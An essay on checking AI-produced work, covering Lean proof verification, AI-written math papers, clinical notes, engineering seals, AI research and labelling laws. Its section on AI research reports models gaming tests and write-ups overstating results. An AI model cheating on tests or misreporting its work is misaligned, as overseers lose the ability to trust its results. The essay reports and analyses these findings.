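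Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software that checks proofs written in a formal language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes this statement in Lean, where every term has an exact definition. A number is even, for example, if it equals some whole number added to itself. They then write the proof. If the two numbers are a + a and b + b, their sum equals (a + b) + (a + b), and the proof justifies this step by citing earlier theorems about regrouping and reordering sums.

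Lean expands this into a complete record of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by a fixed set of logical rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already accepted. If the author had written a + b + 1 by mistake, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof.

A proof's author doesn't have to be reliable if software checks the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". A chatbot can submit a thousand faulty proofs and one good one, and only the good one will pass. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, notes that once the statement is correct, in theory only the proof's existence matters, not its contents. Hiding the use of AI doesn't help a proof pass, and better AI mostly leads to more valid proofs.

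Kernels can have bugs, though, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and also proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if the underlying set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still cause a wrong answer, so there is a second version of con-leche in another programming language. A false proof would go undetected only if all these programs accepted it, which is much less likely than one program accepting it.

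An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, and mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Con-leche's developer, Breitner, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### What a person still has to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

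That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a very short proof.

A specialist can often spot such errors in a few lines, but some statements need many definitions. The company Axiom used AI to verify the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions it needs take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a careless error in a definition would probably make the theorem false, but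 the proof does not rule out an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

The post recommends asking four questions about any AI-generated Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the proof use only the accepted axioms? An author could otherwise add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.
- Does an independent kernel agree?

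Even compiling the code can be difficult. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to verify Fermat's Last Theorem, and the blogger's computer ran out of memory trying to compile them. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website applied the four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files also failed to compile under the newest version of Lean. Both problems have since been fixed.

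### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematics problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena reports that none of the three had Lean code.

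A kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so the withdrawals fit the case for Lean, but they are weak evidence for it. The three papers shared one mistake, and about 55% of all the papers had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper was slightly more likely than not to be in one without code. The way the kernel works is a much better reason to trust it.

Lean code also doesn't guarantee that anyone has verified a paper's main result. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code (13%), the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original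 problems. In mid-November many papers still had not been through all four of Xena's tests, though the blogger had no reason to expect failures.

The matching is easy for some of the most important results. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its result takes nine lines and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. An outside group has also replicated the check. A mathematician can therefore trust the result after reading only those nine lines.

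About 400 papers had no code, and OpenAI warned that some of these results "could have issues". At two weeks per paper, one referee would need about 15 years to read them all once. Errors can spread because some papers depend on others. For example, a result about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. They counted 14 papers that had needed repairs, besides the three withdrawals, and called this normal for research mathematics.

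Mathematicians began dividing the reading by field, without a central plan. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 188 of the papers, mostly in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and logic, and marks which groups have Lean code. This helps specialists find the papers they are competent to read but doesn't oblige anyone to read them.

### What journals should read

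The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, proposed a division of labour for journals. OpenAI had approached some of the group's nine members, who include the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, about an advisory board, but they decided to form an independent group instead.

A week before the release, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands the paper yet, the group recommends that the AI company should put it in a repository that no AI company controls, along with the prompts, the cost and, where possible, a formal proof. The company should also disclose how many problems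 of similar difficulty its model failed to solve.

This would spare journals from refereeing hundreds of papers that no author can explain. OpenAI followed only part of the advice. It published statistics on the problems it had attempted, but it used its own repository and released prompts for just ten of the proofs. It said it was still looking at repositories run by mathematicians.

Journals might eventually ask authors for Lean code, which would leave referees to check the formal statement and judge whether the result is interesting. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. A strict requirement would be premature in fields where Mathlib lacks basic definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on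 more than 10,000 lines of code that is not in Mathlib.

### Proofs about software

Programmers usually test software by running it on examples, which can cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A formal proof can cover all of them, even when there are too many to test. An eight-byte input, for example, has 2^64 possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

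Such proofs used to take too much work for most projects. According to Langley, the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. In *Lean*, a March 2026 presentation, de Moura described a general-purpose AI that had converted the compression library zlib into the programming language Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

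Anthropic and its partner Theorem then applied AI to software on a much larger scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points where Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds the libraries unusual inputs to try to make them crash. They show that the compiled test programs will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

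EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the no-crash guarantee applies to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most laptops use other processors, so they run different compiled code. A function that the test programs never call could still contain a bug.

The larger limit is that a program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. A library that reads dates could satisfy the proof while getting every date wrong, unless its programmers had included a check that caught the mistake. To rule this out, someone would have to specify the right date for every input and prove that the library returns it. But the property Claude did prove holds whether a person or an AI wrote the library.

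### Truth and credit

A signed mathematics paper claims that its theorem is true and that its authors found the proof. Lean can check only whether the theorem is true. If a student devises a proof and a classmate gets the same one from a chatbot, Lean will accept both. A hiring committee trying to judge which of them is the better mathematician faces the same problem as a prize jury with two identical stories.

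A dispute over credit can continue after the mathematics is settled, as it did with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company announced solutions that "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time, and supplied a Lean proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) see little doubt that the result is correct, although they find the ordinary-language proof mostly incomprehensible. Mathematicians were still angry about how OpenAI had obtained the result and questioned whether it had credited other people's ideas. The Lean proof can't resolve those complaints because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

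Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) describes a similar dispute in August. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of its results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Those standards also require citing the people whose ideas a proof uses, even when the proof is correct.

Verified proofs can also be of little use to other mathematicians. After the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions, the team already working on the project found it easier to start again than to clean up the code. Avigad and colleagues argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to understand or extend the mathematics.

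### Careers when proofs are cheap

Mathematicians have traditionally given most credit to the first person to prove a result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If a model that can produce such results becomes widely available, a list of new theorems will be much weaker evidence of a job applicant's ability.

In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what to reward instead. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends putting less weight on being first, especially where AI can produce the argument with little effort. It recommends that departments give credit for asking good questions, formalising results, maintaining shared libraries and turning verified AI proofs into readable mathematics. It also recommends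 that they value a person's independent proof even if an AI has produced the same result, which would protect a doctoral student who spends three years on a problem that a company's model then solves in an afternoon.

AI can also suggest questions, write Lean code and draft explanations, so a department that counts expositions instead of theorems will still have to work out who produced them. The report suggests that applicants submit explanatory videos, which is slightly better, but someone can read a chatbot's script aloud. A talk followed by unscripted questions is much better evidence, for the same reason that an oral exam is.

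The report also recommends either that authors specify who did what, as laboratory scientists often do, or that every author understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility". Mathematicians would then be responsible for their papers much as lawyers are for their briefs, even when software had confirmed the proof.

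Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, likewise want the same standard of correctness whatever tool a mathematician uses, and say authorship and recognition need rethinking. They doubt blanket bans would work, because mathematicians might hide their AI use. The Harvard report calls on mathematicians to preserve ways of contributing that don't depend on AI, but it leaves journal publishing as a possible topic for a later summit.

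AGMAI wants AI companies to help pay for people to understand the companies' results, by giving money to existing nonprofits that would decide how to spend it. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences. This could create paid work for young mathematicians, though it would make part of their field dependent on companies whose products have devalued some of their skills.

### Which work has such a check

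Few kinds of work can be checked completely, because a complete check requires both an exact definition of success and a way to show that the work meets it in every case.

| Work | What a check can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Whether the theorem follows from the axioms | Who found the proof and whether anyone understands it |
| A compression program | Whether every file comes back unchanged | Whether it suits the people who use it |
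| A legal brief | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether it makes the best argument |
| A report of an experiment | Whether the statistics follow from the data | Whether the researchers collected the data as described |
| A short story | Whether it keeps to the word limit | Whether it is any good and who wrote it |

More software could be checked this way as AI makes proofs easier to produce, provided that people can specify what the software should do. Experiments are harder to check, because no analysis of a data file can prove that the measurements took place. If a short story prize could define a good story precisely enough for software to check, it would mostly receive stories written to fit the definition.

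## What this predicts for medicine, engineering and AI research

No proof assistant can confirm that a doctor's note describes the patient, or that an engineer's drawing suits the soil beneath a building. Institutions responsible for such work still have to choose between regulating how people do it and regulating what they produce. The record of prizes, journals and examinations suggests that rules about the origin of work will mainly bind people who volunteer the truth, because enforcing such rules requires observing how the work is done, and professionals do most of their work unobserved.

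The need for observation is hard to dispute, because a doctor and a chatbot can produce the same note, and clinical notes are usually too short and full of stock phrases to give a detector much evidence. The claim that professionals work unobserved is easier to dispute, because a hospital owns its computers and can record what happens on them. The conclusion includes the word "mainly" because some people obey rules that nobody can reliably enforce, as some did under ICML's randomised ban.

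### What employers can record

An employer can supply an AI tool and log every prompt, draft and edit, which gives it evidence that no literary prize has. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They produced 7,545 notes, and the vendor reported how much of the text the physicians had changed.

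Logs work best where the employer permits AI. A doctor who has an approved AI scribe has little reason to avoid it. If the hospital bans AI, the same doctor can describe the symptoms to a chatbot on a personal phone and type the answer into the record, and the hospital's log will show only typing. Logs can therefore help enforce a rule such as "use this tool and no other", but they are much less useful for enforcing a total ban.

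A log also doesn't show whether anyone was paying attention. If a doctor signs a draft unchanged, the draft may have been perfect or the doctor may not have read it. Someone has to compare the note with what happened, and in the pilot the physicians evaluated only 356 notes, or 4.7%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* finds that few researchers have compared real drafts with the notes clinicians finally signed. A hospital could test attention directly by occasionally planting an error in a draft and holding back the note until someone removed the error.

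### A prize protects entrants, a hospital protects patients

A rule against AI work protects the other entrants in a prize, but in a hospital it protects patients. A jury that unknowingly honours an AI-written story wrongs the other entrants, however good the story is. When a hospital unknowingly acts on an AI's correct diagnosis, it treats no rival unfairly, and the patient is better off than with a person's wrong diagnosis. Evasion of the rule therefore matters less to a hospital than its patients' outcomes.

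Hospitals can measure how well mammograms are read without settling whether a person or AI did the work. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Still, a rule that only people may read mammograms would probably have delayed diagnosis for some of these women, especially at clinics that followed it strictly.

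Hospitals have a reason to record where work came from. If a software update makes an AI scribe leave out allergies, the hospital must find every affected note. A tired doctor's mistake usually affects a few patients, but a widely used model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

### Who answers for a note or a scan

Current medical rules mostly combine a responsible signer with a check on the result. Hospitals in Medicare, the American public insurance programme, must have the person responsible for a service authenticate the entry in the patient's record, whoever drafted it. Software that marks possible tumours or polyps generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device. For that clearance, the regulator checks the software's results before sale and on a sample of cases, so the check cannot catch an error about a particular patient.

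It also can't guarantee that software will work as well elsewhere. Sánchez cites a sepsis-warning model, already used in hospitals, that scored an AUROC of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Guessing would score 0.5. The EU AI Act will require logs and human oversight for AI in many medical devices, but those requirements don't apply yet. AI scribes are usually exempt from device rules because regulators treat them as clerical tools. The accuracy of an AI-drafted note therefore depends almost entirely on the person who signs it.

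### Whether the signer finds the errors

Training doctors to evaluate AI output does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training that covered this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

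If the errors didn't lower scores in the three untouched cases, they lowered them by about 28 points in each of the others. But every physician had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better with none. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Doctors can evidently fail to use good advice as well as follow bad advice, and a doctor's sign-off doesn't guarantee that the better judgement was chosen.

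Experience may help people catch AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that senior staff should do the checking.

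Knowing that a first opinion came from AI might also make reviewers more sceptical. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from AI rather than a person. Pairing an AI first reader with a human second reader was still less accurate overall than pairing two humans, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

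Hospitals can also give reviewers better information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who again reviewed six recommendations, three with planted errors, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The improvement is encouraging, but these physicians were relying partly on other AI models to decide when to doubt ChatGPT's recommendations.

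### Omissions and rare errors

Reviewers can correct many errors in a written record. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes a stronger version of this point about legal work. A lawyer can look up a citation that appears in a draft, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. AI reviewers also have trouble finding omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems to review. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak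 did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, in an audit of 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes for the same patients by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so the omissions were probably minor. All but the least experienced physician removed the invented treatment from the AI draft.

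Reviewers may also check less as drafts improve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked AI-written briefs of company accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking everything would take nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, though not in the pattern their theory predicted.

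A perfectly calculating reviewer would catch every error when 5% of briefs were wrong, and none when 4% were. People are unlikely to change so abruptly, and patients can still benefit if reviewers become less careful. Suppose better AI cuts the share of notes with errors from 5% to 1%, and doctors respond by catching 40% of the errors instead of 80%. The share of signed notes with errors still falls, from 1% to 0.6%. A hospital that measured only the share of errors its doctors caught would mistake this improvement for a decline.

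### Whether skills fade

A doctor who relies on AI might lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Some evidence comes from a Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez considers this suggestive but not conclusive, because something else may have changed over the same period.

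Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with software that marks possible polyps, then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before using the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate did not differ significantly from the first. Experienced doctors' rates changed little, from 28.3% before to 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards.

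The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one doubtful. The fall in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, multiplies the odds of detection by 0.73. Pedersen and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals for the change in odds ran from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so both narrowly exclude 0.73. However, the Norwegian researchers counted polyps by size instead of adenomas, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Many of the doctors had also used the software for only about 100 examinations, which may be too few for a skill to fade.

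### An engineer's seal

Engineering relies even more openly on a responsible signer. In the United States, a licensed engineer seals a drawing to accept responsibility for it. The Alabama Administrative Code permits this only if the work was done under the engineer's "responsible charge". That test can apply to a draft by AI as easily as to one by a junior colleague.

In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, North Carolina's licensing board for engineers and surveyors (2025) explains what responsible charge requires. Engineers must control the work throughout and be able to reproduce the AI's output without AI. They should also keep records of the data they put in, the results and how they checked them. In an ethics programme, the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), reminds engineers that they bear the burden of demonstrating responsible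 charge.

Requiring engineers to be able to reproduce the output is a good way to catch omissions, since an engineer who reworks a calculation may find a load that the AI left out. But engineers who can redo the work may not do so. If AI saves a firm three days on a design, repeating everything would use up the saving, so engineers will probably repeat only the parts that worry them. The records also help, though a board may see them only after a complaint.

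Chantell Cornett, a member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes a sensible way to handle such complaints in *Licensure Exchange* (2026), the newsletter of NCEES, the national council of engineering and surveying boards. Cornett argues that investigators should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility, rather than "Did the licensee use AI?" The proposal, which is Cornett's opinion and not the council's policy, would let a board judge a case without proving which lines of a drawing a machine had produced.

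An engineer's seal gives no assurance if the engineer never applied it. NCEES (2026) calls fraudulent seals and documents a growing issue that needs attention as technology evolves. A forged seal is still easier to expose than undisclosed chatbot use, because a building department can ask the named engineer whether the drawing is theirs.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies can observe their own work better than almost any other employer. Their AI agents run on company computers, so the company can log nearly every command. The law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. It doesn't limit how much of the research AI may do, and developers don't need a licence or professional seal to train a model.

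The hard part is checking what the agents produce. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that people increasingly use AI to write the tests and check the code as well. If a model misinterprets a task, another copy may make the same mistake when writing the test, and the faulty code will pass. Using models from different developers should reduce this risk, since Litvak's systems caught far more errors together than any one did alone.

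A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, with length defined as the hours of work a skilled human would need. The result was 11.3 hours when attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Tests that AI agents might game therefore need stronger protection than the checks in earlier cases such as music charts, where musicians might cheat but the songs themselves could not interfere with the count.

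Written reports can mislead too. Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups overstated the results. In a shorter account with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) conclude, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

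The test covered only one human method, and human researchers exaggerate too. But a manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the projects went better than they did. Measuring the new methods against the old one would have shown the exaggeration.

Such checks are harder for open-ended questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents spent up to six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors, who had already spent months on the same questions, graded the results and rejected both. A company whose agents produce hundreds of results a week won't have reviewers that well prepared for each one.

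### Laws that require marking

Marking laws try to make AI output identifiable by requiring AI companies to put a signal in it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form software can read. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, report that these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* instead dates the marking duty from 2 December. The later date probably reflects the extra time lawmakers gave providers whose systems were already on the market.

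A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply (Punto Informatico, *AI Act*). The EU has also issued guidelines on visible labels. In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) warns designers that the familiar sparkle icon isn't enough.

Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers can avoid labelling AI content. For AI text on a matter of public interest, for example, the law accepts human review and someone's editorial responsibility in place of a label. The labelling duty for text covers only text published to inform the public, so it wouldn't normally apply to a discharge note or an engineer's calculations. The generator must still mark its text, but copying and editing can remove the mark.

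China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. A provider may supply a copy without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log for at least six months. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment delayed it until August 2026. The Act doesn't cover text such as clinical notes, legal briefs and computer code.

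### Five predictions

If this analysis is right, the following should happen.

1. If an employer bans AI for some kind of document but lets workers keep their phones, anonymous surveys will find at least twice as many users as the employer's logs do. Surveys and logs that roughly agreed at most such employers would refute this.
2. If AI drafts become more accurate and nothing else about reviewing changes, people will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Researchers could plant errors in 10% of one group's drafts and 1% of another's. Equal catch rates would refute the prediction.
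3. If engineering boards keep judging AI-assisted work by responsible charge, their disciplinary cases will turn on bad designs, missing records and misused seals. Regular penalties for AI use alone, where the design was sound and the engineer could explain it, would refute this.
4. If AI companies let models write the code, the tests and the report, independent reruns will find exaggerated results more often than in comparable human projects. A random sample of reruns that found no difference would refute this.
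5. If governments fully enforce the marking laws, software will still fail to identify most AI text in professional records. An audit that found readable marks in most AI-drafted notes and reports a year after someone signed them would refute this.
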